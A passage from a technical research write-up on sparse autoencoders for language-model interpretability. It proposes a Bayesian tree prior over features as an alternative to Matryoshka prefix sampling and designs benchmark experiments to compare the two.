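| Depth | 2 levels | 4 levels | 2 or 4 layers | No tree | Inferred, up to a cap |
| Children per parent | 16 or 64 | Learned | Learned | No tree | Inferred |
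| Size of each level | By hand | By hand | By hand | Only the total, by hand | Inferred, up to a cap |
| Active latents | 32 parents, one child each | Target of 50 per level | Target for each layer | Maximum per input | Depends on the rest of the model |
| Other settings | Weight of the top-level error | Share without parents, penalty weight, replacement rate | Minimum activity of a parent, when to move children | Stopping point | $\gamma$, noise level, truncation, or priors for them |

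The linked forest and Tree SAE already learn how many children each parent has, which removes one of the nCRP's main advantages. A nonparametric prior would also infer depth and level sizes, but it would need its own settings, and in the topic models such settings could strongly affect the size of a tree.

Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the tree's shape matters. They changed one part of the linked forest at a time and measured the mismatch between parents and children.

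| Version | Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Standard forest | 21.3 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| Every latent must have a parent | 24.0 |
| Links fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| No penalty on parent-child differences | 29.7 |
| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |

Restricting the shape of the tree or fixing it early increased the mismatch by 1.5 to 2.9, while training the SAEs separately increased it by 14.8. The number of layers in Tree SAE also made little difference to absorption or splitting. Most of the measured improvement therefore seems to come from training parents and children together, which existing methods already do.

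None of these experiments learned the tree's depth and level sizes from the data, so a further gain remains possible. But Matryoshka training and Tree SAE already reduce absorption so much that a tree prior has limited room to improve on that measure. There is more room to improve the links between latents. The linked forest and Tree SAE give each latent at most one parent and don't estimate how likely that link is to be right. A posterior over trees could assign high probability to "comma" belonging under "punctuation mark" while leaving the parent of another latent uncertain. These probabilities would be useful only if they were accurate, and a model that relied on activation coverage alone could assign very high probability to a false link.

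## How would a tree prior be built for a large model's activations?

No published work fits a tree prior to a language model's activations, so the model below is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and its numbers come from calculations rather than experiments. It would infer from the data most of what designers now decide when they pick prefix lengths, but it relies on assumptions about noise and independence that real activations violate. Fitting a tree to the latents of an existing SAE would take much less compute and is a sensible place to start.

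### The model

Every node $v$ of an infinite tree is a feature with a direction $d_v$ of length 1, and the root is always on. An activation arises in three steps:

1. Going down from the root, each node switches on with probability $\rho_v$ if its parent is on. If its parent is off, it stays off.
2. Each active node gets a positive strength $s_v = s_{\text{pa}(v)}\,g_v$, where $\text{pa}(v)$ is its parent and the root has strength 1. The multiplier $g_v$ is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution.
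3. The activation is a constant $b$, plus each active direction times its strength, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate.

Let $z_v$ be 1 if a node is on and 0 if it is off. The joint density for one token is

$$p(x,z,g \mid \rho, D) = \mathcal{N}\Big(x \,\Big|\, b + \sum_v z_v s_v d_v,\; \sigma^2 I\Big) \prod_v \Big[\rho_v^{z_v}(1-\rho_v)^{1-z_v}\Big]^{z_{\text{pa}(v)}} p(g_v)^{z_v},$$

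and any pattern with a child on and its parent off has probability zero. Multiplying over all tokens, and by priors $p(\rho)$ and $p(D)$ for the rates and directions, gives the full joint density.

The children of each node $v$ get their rates from a separate Indian buffet process (IBP). The $k$th child has rate $u_1 u_2 \cdots u_k$, with each $u_j$ drawn from $\text{Beta}(\alpha_v, 1)$, so an active node has $\alpha_v$ active children on average. With $\alpha_v = 20$ at the root and 0.5 everywhere else, an average token has 20 active features on the first level, 10 on the second, 5 on the third and so on, for a total of 40, as in the main Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Heaukulani and colleagues derive the beta diffusion tree as the limit of a similar scheme of nested feature allocations.

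Strengths multiply down the tree because independent strengths could bring absorption back. Suppose 10% of tokens are punctuation marks and 4% are commas. The parent constraint then saves 0.0025 nats per token compared with an absorbed dictionary. But if $p$ and $c$ rise and fall together from comma to comma, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a noise variance of 0.1, a model with independent strengths loses about 0.13 nats per comma. That is 0.005 nats per token, twice the saving, so the absorbed dictionary would score better. Multiplying the strengths removes this loss. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) lists a positive correlation between parent and child strengths among its requirements for a good hierarchy.

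The log-normal distribution also prevents an unrelated parent from satisfying the constraint by being on very weakly. If a node's multiplier has a median of 1 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3, a value of 0.1 is about 27 nats less probable than a value of 1. The rectified Gaussian in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of artificial data for testing SAEs, would suit this model less well because it can produce strengths close to zero.

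Finally, $p(D)$ should favour child directions that are perpendicular to their parents' directions. Measurements of concept geometry support this preference, which also determines how much of the parent's direction to include in the child's.

### The training objective

The exact posterior is out of reach, so training maximizes an evidence lower bound on a truncated tree with at most $K$ nodes. For token $t$, let $\pi_{tv}$ be the encoder's probability that node $v$ is on if its parent is on. The probability that the node is on at all is then $r_{tv} = \pi_{tv}\, r_{t,\text{pa}(v)}$. The objective is

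$$\log p(\rho) + \log p(D) + \sum_t \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x_t \mid z_t, g_t)] - \sum_v r_{t,\text{pa}(v)}\, \text{KL}(\pi_{tv} \,\|\, \rho_v) - \sum_v r_{tv}\, \text{KL}(q(g_{tv}) \,\|\, p(g_v)) \Big\}.$$

The expectation is minus the expected squared reconstruction error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a term that depends only on $\sigma$, so a smaller error raises the objective. The other two terms penalize switches and strengths, and a node adds nothing to either when its parent is off. The noise variance sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and these penalties and can be learned during training, so there is no sparsity weight $\lambda$ to choose. The rates and directions are estimated as single values here, not distributions. This is reasonable for common features, which have millions of examples, but it overstates the certainty about rare ones.

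The program can compute the expected error from the means and variances of the latent values, without sampling switches. This avoids the noise that ruined latent selection in Baker and Li's variational SAE. Under this prior, truncating the tree to its 65,536 most common nodes loses only about 0.02 of the 40 features active on an average token.

### An encoder that respects the tree

An ordinary SAE encoder scores each latent separately, so it can't combine evidence about a child with evidence about its parent. The following encoder can:

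1. A linear layer gives each node an initial score $\ell_v$, the log-likelihood ratio between on and off.
2. An upward pass, from the leaves to the root, computes the message $m_v = \ln\big(1 - \rho_v + \rho_v e^{\ell_v + \sum m_c}\big)$, where the sum covers the node's children.
3. A downward pass sets the log-odds of $\pi_v$ to $\ln\frac{\rho_v}{1-\rho_v} + \ell_v + \sum m_c$ and multiplies by the parent's probability to get $r_v$.
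4. The encoder recomputes the scores from what the other nodes leave unexplained, moves part of the way towards the new values, and repeats the passes a few times.

A child's probability can never exceed its parent's. The two passes add little computation, but each correction in step 4 takes about as much computation as a correction in BeFOND, roughly two encoder passes.

Suppose the model reads a comma in an English text, and the tree has three nodes below the root. "Punctuation mark" and "French" are directly under the root, and "comma" is under "punctuation mark". To keep the arithmetic simple, the directions are perpendicular, all strengths are 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. A node's score is then $(2\,x \cdot d_v - 1)/0.2$.

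| Node | Rate given parent | $x \cdot d_v$ | Score $\ell_v$ | Probability of being on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation mark | 0.10 | 1.1 | 6 | 0.999 |
| Comma | 0.40 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.972 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.2 | −3 | 0.003 |

The comma's message to its parent is $\ln(0.6 + 0.4e^4) = 3.1$, which matters when the direct evidence for the parent is weak. If the activation's dot product with $p$ were only 0.5, the parent's score would be zero, and its probability of being on would be 10% without the message and 71% with it. A program that skips the children of inactive parents would save computation but lose this evidence, so it should skip only children whose parents have very negative scores.

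The example leaves a small remainder of $0.1p - 0.07c + 0.2f$, where $f$ is the direction for "French". Learned strengths would account for most of the $p$ and $c$ terms. The program saves what is left, along with a record of the active nodes, and uses both when it grows the tree.

### Adding, merging and removing nodes

Gradient descent can't change the tree's shape, so training would alternate between ordinary batches and occasional changes to its structure, as Hu and colleagues did with topic trees.

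To grow the tree, the program picks a node and proposes a new child along the direction in which the remainders vary most, using only tokens where that node is on. Suppose the proposed feature is on for 5% of commas, at strength 1, with the noise variance still at 0.1, so it improves the fit by 5 nats each time it is on. If the program rounds every switch to on or off, encoding the switch under "comma" takes $H(0.05)/0.05 = 3.97$ nats per occurrence. Under the root, the same feature is on for 0.2% of all tokens, and encoding its switch takes 7.21 nats per occurrence. The feature is therefore worth adding only under "comma".

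A new direction in Gemma 2 2B also adds 2,304 free parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation, applies a penalty of half the logarithm of the number of examples for each parameter. With 10,000 occurrences, the total penalty is about 10,600 nats, slightly more than the 10,300 nats by which the feature improves the fit, so rarer features of this strength would not get a node.

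The program also needs to merge nodes. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) points out that the beta process, which underlies the IBP, has no mechanism for identifying two directions as redundant, even if they are almost parallel. The paper's method clusters the directions. A simpler rule for a tree is to propose merging siblings with nearly parallel directions and accept the merge if the objective rises. The program can remove nodes by the same test, attaching a removed node's children to its parent.

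To undo absorption, the program takes a child whose direction contains the direction of its likely parent. In a single step, it subtracts the shared part from the child's direction, attaches the child to that parent and turns the parent on for all the child's tokens. In the comma example, this gains 0.0025 nats per token, or 2,500 nats per million tokens. Each proposed parent should also pass the reconstruction test of Cao and colleagues, because a latent can be active on a child's tokens by chance.

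### A prefix weight is not a firing rate

Prefix distributions and IBP priors are different things, although both produce a list of decreasing numbers. The table compares a Pareto prefix distribution with parameter 0.5 and minimum 1, as in the toy experiment of Bussmann and colleagues but without the upper limit, with a flat IBP that has ten active features per token. The last column shows a power law with the same average.

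| Latent $k$ | Chance that a random prefix includes it, $k^{-0.5}$ | Expected firing rate under the IBP, $(10/11)^k$ | Firing rate under a power law, $0.945\,k^{-1.1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.00007 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | $4 \times 10^{-42}$ | 0.0005 |

The prefix column shows a training weight. Each batch uses nine random prefixes and the full dictionary, so latent 1 takes part in ten reconstructions and latent 100 in 1.9 on average. This weight affects how strongly training pushes each latent to be useful without the later ones. It doesn't specify how often a latent should fire, so latent 100 could fire on 20% of tokens or on one in a million.

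The IBP column gives predicted firing rates, which affect the decision on every token. A feature with a rate of 0.00007 has prior log-odds of −9.5, so with a noise variance of 1, it would have to lower the squared error by 19 before "on" became more probable than "off". Under the power law, feature 100 would need a reduction of only about 10. Training can also correct a firing rate by counting how often the feature is on, but no similar count could correct a prefix weight, because nothing in the activations corresponds directly to it.

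### Heavy tails

The IBP column falls much faster than measured firing rates do. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, the firing rates of three SAEs roughly followed a power law in the middle of their range, with rates proportional to rank raised to a power between −1.0 and −1.2. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law when it describes word frequencies. When it fixed the number of tokens assigned to each feature, a Zipf distribution recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than a uniform one. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports Zipf-like vocabularies in the SAE latents of text-retrieval models.

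Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2011), in *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*, describe priors with this behaviour. For clustering, they use the Pitman–Yor process, which changes the stick-breaking fractions from $\text{Beta}(1,\theta)$ to

$$V_i \sim \text{Beta}(1-\delta,\; \theta + i\delta),$$

where the discount $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. Later fractions tend to be smaller, so more of the stick remains for rare clusters. The same change turns the IBP into a three-parameter version. The number of features seen in $N$ tokens then grows like $N^\delta$ instead of $\log N$, and the rate of the $k$th most common feature falls like $k^{-1/\delta}$.

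The expected number of features is very sensitive to the discount $\delta$. With 40 active features per token, $\theta = 1$ and 500 million tokens, it is about 820 for $\delta = 0$, 60,000 for $\delta = 0.3$ and two million for $\delta = 0.5$. Matching the measured power law would take a discount of at least 0.83, but $\delta = 0.85$ implies more than a billion features, which is more than the number of tokens. The power law therefore can't continue indefinitely. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding* reports a sharp drop among the rarest latents, although it used only 100,000 tokens, too few to measure very low rates. Gao and colleagues counted activations across 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of the firing rate was roughly normal, which also means fewer very rare latents than a power law predicts.

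The tree proposed above has heavy tails even with ordinary IBPs, because a rare feature's rate is a product of the rates along its path. Adding up the contributions of all levels, the expected density of nodes with overall firing rate $u$ is

$$\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \frac{20}{u}\,\frac{\big(0.5\ln(1/u)\big)^{\ell-1}}{(\ell-1)!} = 20\,u^{-1.5}.$$

This matches a three-parameter IBP whose discount equals the average number of active children per active node, here 0.5. It implies about 1.6 million features in 500 million tokens. Lowering the average to 0.3 children, with 28 active features on the first level, keeps the average token at 40 active features but reduces the total to about 49,000.

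But the tree's heavy tail of rare features comes from its depth. A feature that fires on one token in a million would be about eight levels down on average. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, expect feature trees to be shallow. A shallow tree needs a three-parameter IBP at each node, so that a feature for a rare word can be directly under "noun" with no intermediate features.

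Neither version makes the number of active features per token heavy-tailed. Broderick and colleagues prove that this number can't follow a power law if the firing rates have a finite sum. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (2017), which applies such priors to international trade, mentions as a drawback that the number of features per item still follows a Poisson distribution. A flat model with a mean of 40 has a standard deviation of 6.3. The tree's standard deviation is 12.6, because each active parent adds a varying number of descendants.

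Heavy tails also make training less reliable. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used artificial data to compare SAE encoders with sparse coding, which solves for each code separately. When feature frequencies followed Zipf's law, dictionary learning became more volatile and the advantage of sparse coding shrank.

### Is the arbitrary choice removed or moved?

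The model has more settings than a list of five prefix lengths, but unlike the prefix lengths, most of them can be learned by optimizing an objective.

| Setting | What it controls | Can the data set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrations and discount | Number of features, width and depth of the tree | Yes, with a broad prior for each |
| Maximum depth | Longest path | Partly, since the data can leave levels unused |
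| Strength prior | How much each feature varies | Mean and spread yes, log-normal form no |
| Noise variance | How much evidence a feature needs | Yes, if the noise really is Gaussian |
| Truncation | Largest possible dictionary | No, but a larger run can check it |
| Preference for perpendicular directions | How much of the parent goes into the child | Hardly, because the data often can't tell |
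| Schedule for structural changes | Which trees the search reaches | No |

Adams and colleagues set a precedent for learning the concentrations by sampling all three settings that shape their tree along with everything else in the model. Reconstruction error alone can't set prefix lengths in the same way.

Some arbitrariness does move to other parameters. For example, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) derives a penalty on the number of dictionary directions from a Bayesian model, but that model contains a threshold for counting a direction as used, a sharpness for that threshold and a parameter for the coefficients.

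The noise variance is the setting that needs the most care. Suppose the model leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, spread evenly over 2,304 coordinates. A feature that accounts for 1% of the variance on a token then raises the log-likelihood by $0.01 \times 2{,}304/(2 \times 0.3) = 38$ nats, enough to justify switching it on even if it fires only once in a million tokens. As the tree grows, the unexplained variance falls, so the same feature adds more nats and even weaker features become worth adding. Fixing the noise variance by hand therefore largely determines the dictionary size. Learning it avoids that choice but makes the size depend on how well the Gaussian assumption holds.

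### Choosing the size by description length

There is a simpler way to let data choose the dictionary size. The minimum description length principle selects the model that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits, counting the model itself. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied it to dictionaries, and Ayonrinde and colleagues applied it to SAEs. For a code with $L_0$ active latents out of $D$, each stored with $B$ bits, they give an approximate upper limit of

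$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token. An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 needs about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the activation directly. A dictionary with one entry for every possible activation has only one active latent, but naming it takes 13,993 bits. Sparsity alone would prefer that dictionary, while description length rejects it.

The idea was tested on images of handwritten digits by training SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error. The shortest description came from an SAE whose latents looked like pen strokes. The latents of sparser SAEs resembled whole digits, and those of denser SAEs resembled small fragments.

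Description length is another reason to use a tree. With 40 active latents out of 65,536 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 920 bits per token. Suppose instead that the dictionary has 256 parents with 255 children each, and a token has 20 active parents with one active child each. Naming a parent or child then takes about 8 bits, and the total falls to 600. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose such a tree decoder and show that coding the child only when the parent is on always saves bits, but they trained only ordinary SAEs. Storing the dictionary adds only 2.4 bits per token over 500 million tokens, since 65,536 directions of width 2,304 take 1.2 billion bits at 8 bits per number.

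Description length and the tree prior rest on the same mathematics, because an event of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) makes this connection for a penalty that counts each dictionary direction once if any input uses it. In practice, description length requires a separate training run for each candidate size. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest a Bayesian prior as one way to avoid it. But a few ordinary SAE runs are far simpler than training a tree of variable shape, so description length is the better tool if the aim is only to choose a size. The tree prior is worth its extra complexity only if the tree's links, or the uncertainty about them, are useful.

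### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats tokens as exchangeable, although tokens from the same text are correlated. If 1% of documents are French, ten successive tokens are all French about 1% of the time, but a model with independent tokens gives this a probability of $10^{-20}$. It would also count a French novel as 100,000 separate pieces of evidence, which would give far too much certainty about any feature in it. Lubana and colleagues found that the dimensionality of activations rises steadily along a text, which also violates exchangeability. A fixed average of 40 active features is therefore probably too high early in a text and too low later on. Giving each document its own firing rates, with a hierarchical beta process, would help with the French novel. *The continuum-of-urns scheme, generalized beta and Indian buffet processes, and hierarchies thereof* (Roy, 2015) shows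 that such hierarchies also exist for the heavy-tailed versions.

Some concepts have several parents. A tree can represent a comma in a French text, because "comma" and "French" can be on in separate branches. But suppose the quotation marks « and » occur only in French, where they make up 20% of punctuation marks, and that 10% of tokens are punctuation marks and 5% are French. A tree can put the feature for these marks under "punctuation mark" or "French" but not both. Describing its switch takes 0.0056 nats per token under "punctuation mark", compared with 0.0025 if the feature could require both parents. Grandien and colleagues allow several parents by defining a hierarchy as a directed acyclic graph, in which no path leads back to its start. The objective above would still work for such a graph, but the encoder's two passes would no longer be exact.

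Other latents are on for a large share of tokens. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that these dense latents often form pairs with opposite directions. Some track a token's position or part of speech. When they removed the directions that dense latents used and retrained the SAE, few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that dense latents reflect the activations rather than a fault in training. A tree with only positive strengths would need two nodes for each pair, and these nodes would be on so often that they could become false parents of many rare features. It would be better to model dense latents outside the tree, using a few directions that are always on and can have negative strengths.

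Curved features are harder to represent with a tree. Suppose a model arranges times of day around a circle. Eight evenly spaced directions leave about 5% of the variance unexplained, and sixteen leave 1.3%. The tree would represent the circle as a parent with eight or sixteen children, and the number would depend on the noise variance, not on any real division of the day. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* analyses how SAEs divide their latents among such features. If feature frequencies fall as rank to the power −1.5, and a feature's error falls as the number of its latents to the power −0.1, a dictionary ten times as large discovers only about 5.4 times as many features. The remaining latents divide common features more finely. Allowing a node to have two or three directions instead of one would represent the circle exactly, but would require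 choosing the number of directions for each node.

The model's noise term also contains structure, and Shi and colleagues define this remainder as "unmodeled structure or noise". If the unexplained 30% of variance lay mostly in 100 directions, a feature within those directions that accounts for 1% of total variance would gain only 1.7 nats, not 38. A model that assumes equal noise in all 2,304 coordinates would then add many nodes to describe the remainder. Estimating a separate variance for the main noise directions would reduce this problem.

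### Cheaper versions

The option that needs the least compute is to fit a tree to the latents of an existing SAE. This involves recording which latents are on together, then giving each latent the parent that best predicts whether it is on. With 40 active latents per token, there are only 780 pairs to count for each token, so one pass through the data is enough. Researchers have already built such structures without a prior. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* groups latents that are active together into "feature families". Wittenmayer and colleagues used conditional probabilities to build a graph with several parents per latent and evaluated their method in a user study, according to Grandien and colleagues.

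How well this works depends mostly on the latents. Cao and colleagues found that the links built into Tree SAEs identified hierarchical pairs only slightly better than a similarity search over the same latents. The same search found substantially fewer pairs in other SAEs. In tests on image data, Grandien and colleagues found that both full absorption and a gradual form, in which a stronger child weakens its parent, systematically damaged the hierarchies. A tree fitted afterwards can't restore a parent that doesn't fire, so Matryoshka latents are a better starting point than those of an ordinary SAE. A prior would add a probability for each link. To keep these probabilities from becoming too extreme, the program could resample whole documents instead of single tokens.

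A topic hierarchy over documents is almost as easy to build. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) adapts three standard topic models, including LDA, to count SAE latents in place of words, and reports good results on short and abstract texts. Replacing LDA with hierarchical LDA would arrange the topics in a tree. At 40 latents per token, 500 million tokens give 20 billion "words" from a vocabulary of 65,536, within the range that Chen and colleagues handled. Dense latents would probably collect at the root, as "the" does in ordinary text. But the tree would describe which latents occur in the same documents. Latents for "comma" and "punctuation mark" occur in nearly all documents, so the tree couldn't show that a comma is a kind of punctuation mark.

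To study relations between features on a single token, one could fit the full model to a small part of activation space. The closest existing design is the SAE of Muchane and colleagues, which has a few child latents in a small subspace under each top-level latent. Its results for the word "Bayesian" are mixed. One active parent responds most strongly to words such as "Jacobian", "Dirichlet" and "variational", and its child to "singularities" and "trigonometric". Another parent's top words have no obvious connection.

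A tree prior could replace the fixed number of children. For example, a researcher could take 10,000 tokens on which the punctuation latent fires, subtract the latent's contribution from the activations, and keep the 16 directions in which the remainder varies most. With 50 features, even the matrix inversions of the beta diffusion tree would take about $5 \times 10^9$ operations per sweep, well under a second on a GPU running at full speed. The researcher could then run the sampler from many starting points to check whether it keeps producing the same tree.

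## What experiment would show that a tree prior beats prefix sampling?

The most informative experiment would generate artificial activations from a known tree, change the tree's shape without retuning any method, and compare how well each method recovers the parent links. The usual SAE benchmarks can't answer this question because they don't measure recovery of parent links, and most can't reliably distinguish between prefix schemes.

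### What the usual measures miss

*SAEBench* measures reconstruction partly through the language model's own predictions. If $H$ is the model's loss with its original activations, $H^*$ its loss with the SAE's reconstructions and $H_0$ its loss with zeros, the score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H - H_0}.$$

With losses of 2.5, 2.6 and 12.5, the score is 0.99. But an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE, including Matryoshka, explained 67–73% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features used to generate them. The test was hard because the 3,200 feature directions shared 100 dimensions.

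The absorption score uses the first letters of words, which are easy to label. A linear classifier, or probe, gives the direction for "starts with S", and a search finds the main latents for that letter. The score for a word is the share of the letter's direction that comes from other latents. If the S latent contributes 0.5 on "short" and the "short" latent contributes 1.5, the score is 0.75. The score covers only 26 parents, all about spelling, and barely detects hedging. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats two-letter beginnings as children, so that "st" belongs under "s", which gives researchers a small hierarchy with known links in real text.

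Sparse probing trains a classifier on one or a few latents to recognise a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. It uses only the encoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE among its latents, and the score went from 0.858 to 0.857.

Two other tests switch off a concept's latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that conflates two properties, such as profession and gender, and switches off the latents for one of them. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching off one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier. Chanin found both tests unreliable. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data, SCR with its usual ten latents ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

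This weakens some of the evidence on prefix schemes. Bussmann and colleagues relied partly on SCR when they compared fixed and random prefix lengths. In the hedging experiments, weighting short prefixes more heavily unexpectedly improved results on SCR, but that exception may reflect a fault in the measure.

Agreement between training runs is useful, but two runs can learn the same absorbed dictionary. For a tree, researchers should also match the latents of two runs and count how many parent links the runs share.

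### Better likelihood, worse topics

Topic modellers usually report held-out likelihood. An ordinary SAE doesn't define a probability for activations, so it has no such score. The proposed tree model would provide at least a lower bound on held-out likelihood.

A higher likelihood need not mean more understandable topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) gave online workers two tasks. In one, workers had to find an intruder among five of a topic's most probable words, such as "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". In the other, they saw the start of a document and four topics, and had to pick the topic to which the model gave little weight in that document. The researchers compared three flat topic models on newspaper and *Wikipedia* articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics.

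The correlated topic model, which allows topics to be correlated, usually predicted new documents best. With 150 topics on *Wikipedia*, it gave a typical word about 4% more probability than LDA did. But it did worst on the human tasks. Chang and colleagues suggest that an intruder from a closely related topic may be hard to spot. A tree prior also correlates features, so a similar test would need intruders from unrelated branches.

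Likelihood is also a weak test of the tree. With 2,304 coordinates, lowering the unexplained variance by 1% gains about 11.5 nats per token, while moving "comma" from the top level to its place under "punctuation mark" gains about 0.1. Researchers should therefore report the reconstruction term separately from the log-probability of the switches.

### Can benchmarks distinguish prefix schemes?

Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, three times each. The versions used one, two, three or four random inner prefixes at each training step. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the versions with confidence. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from a larger version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and one came from RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of a concept can be changed without affecting others. On several other measures, a different version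 scored best in each set of runs.

The number of random prefixes may matter little, or the measures may be too noisy to detect its effect. Chanin also scored one fixed SAE five times to find the smallest difference that a single comparison can establish:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
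| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Retraining the SAE adds further variation. The audit did not cover the absorption score.

### Artificial activations with known features

*SynthSAEBench* avoids much of this noise because its features are known. It has 16,384 features and generates each activation as follows:

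1. Draw a normal random number for every feature, with some correlation between features, and switch on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds give the features firing rates between 0.05% and 40%, with many more rare features than common ones.
2. Switch off every feature whose parent is off. If several siblings are on, keep one at random.
3. Give each active feature a positive strength, and scale a child's strength by its parent's.
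4. Add up the active directions times their strengths, plus a constant.

The directions are nearly random and have only 768 dimensions, so they overlap. The average cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. The benchmark's developers estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap by a similar amount. The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with four levels and four children per parent. These trees hold 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 have no parent or children. About 34 features are active at once.

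A child's direction contains almost none of its parent's, so the correct dictionary corresponds to $\{p, c\}$ in the comma example. Siblings in the data exclude one another, which the proposed tree prior doesn't require, so the test is fairer than one on data drawn from the prior itself.

The developers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, at several sparsity levels and with five runs at each. They scored how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. They also scored how accurately each latent detected its best-matching feature, using F1, which combines missed and false activations. If commas make up 40% of punctuation, a punctuation latent that misses every comma but makes no other errors has an F1 of 0.75.

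Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures despite poor reconstruction, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes reached 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to do better. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. With more overlap between directions, they explained even more variance, but their feature scores fell. The proposed tree model also refines its code in several steps, so it could overfit in the same way.

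The benchmark is limited for this purpose because it doesn't score parent links, although it contains the information to do so, and because it suits the Matryoshka SAEs unusually well. Its 128 roots are the 128 most common features, and the shortest Matryoshka prefix had 128 latents. The next two prefixes, of 512 and 2,048 latents, match the sizes of the second and third levels. Matryoshka SAEs still led on a deeper hierarchy, but that hierarchy also had 128 roots.

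### Controls

| Control | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs with fixed, random and down-weighted short prefixes | The method improves on current practice |
| Matryoshka SAE with prefixes chosen using the true tree | The improvement is more than a better choice of lengths |
| Tree SAE | The improvement is more than the effect of parent links and a gate |
| The same probabilistic model with every feature directly under the root | The improvement comes from the tree and not from better inference |

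The last control should have the same encoder, correction steps, noise model, rules for adding features and starting weights as the tree model, because Baker and Li found that the effects of such details can look like effects of a prior. Researchers would fit a tree afterwards to the latents of every control that lacks parent links.

The comparison should match compute as well as data. With five corrections per sample, the tree model would need about 11 encoder passes, compared with roughly three for a Matryoshka SAE. Each Matryoshka control should therefore also have a run on about 730 million samples, as well as the one on 200 million.

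### Three stages on artificial data

The experiment would start with the standard *SynthSAEBench* trees. Besides the existing scores, it would measure the share of true links that each method finds and the share of its proposed links that are correct, and combine the two into an F1 score. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, some parents will have no latent, so a link to the nearest ancestor that has one should count as correct.

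Next, researchers would change the shape of the trees but keep every method's settings:

| Trees | Roots | Features in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels, four children per parent (standard) | 128 | 10,880 |
| Seven levels, two children per parent | 128 | 16,256 |
| Two levels, four children per parent | 2,176 | 10,880 |
| Five levels, four children per parent | 32 | 10,912 |
| Standard shape, with some rare roots | 128 | 10,880 |

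In the last version, some roots would be rarer than children in other trees, so sorting features by frequency would no longer recover the levels. For each tree shape, comparing a Matryoshka SAE with fixed prefixes to one with prefixes chosen using the true tree would show how much worse the fixed prefixes perform.

The third stage would use data with no tree structure. In one dataset, every feature would fire independently at the same rate as before, so even the rarest would fire about 100,000 times in 200 million samples. If an unrelated feature were active on 40% of samples, the rare one would fire without it about 60,000 times, so chance can't explain a confident parent link between them. A second dataset would have strong correlations but no strict nesting. In both cases, the correct result is to place every feature directly under the root.

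An SAE takes up to 20 minutes to train on 200 million samples with one H100 GPU. Running seven methods five times each on seven datasets would take about 300 GPU-hours at the larger compute budget, plus the time to search for the best prefixes on each tree.

### Moving to language models

The main test should use Gemma 2 2B. Pythia-160M is small enough for many training runs, but a tie there would not rule out a benefit in larger models. *SAEBench* found that Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on SCR in Gemma 2 2B but not in Pythia-160M, and attributed the difference to weaker representations of the labelled concepts in the smaller model.

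Spelling provides known links, such as "st" under "s". For meanings, researchers could use WordNet's families of related words and fix the measure before the final test, as Zhang and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues also replaced each family's children with words from other families to see whether the result disappeared.

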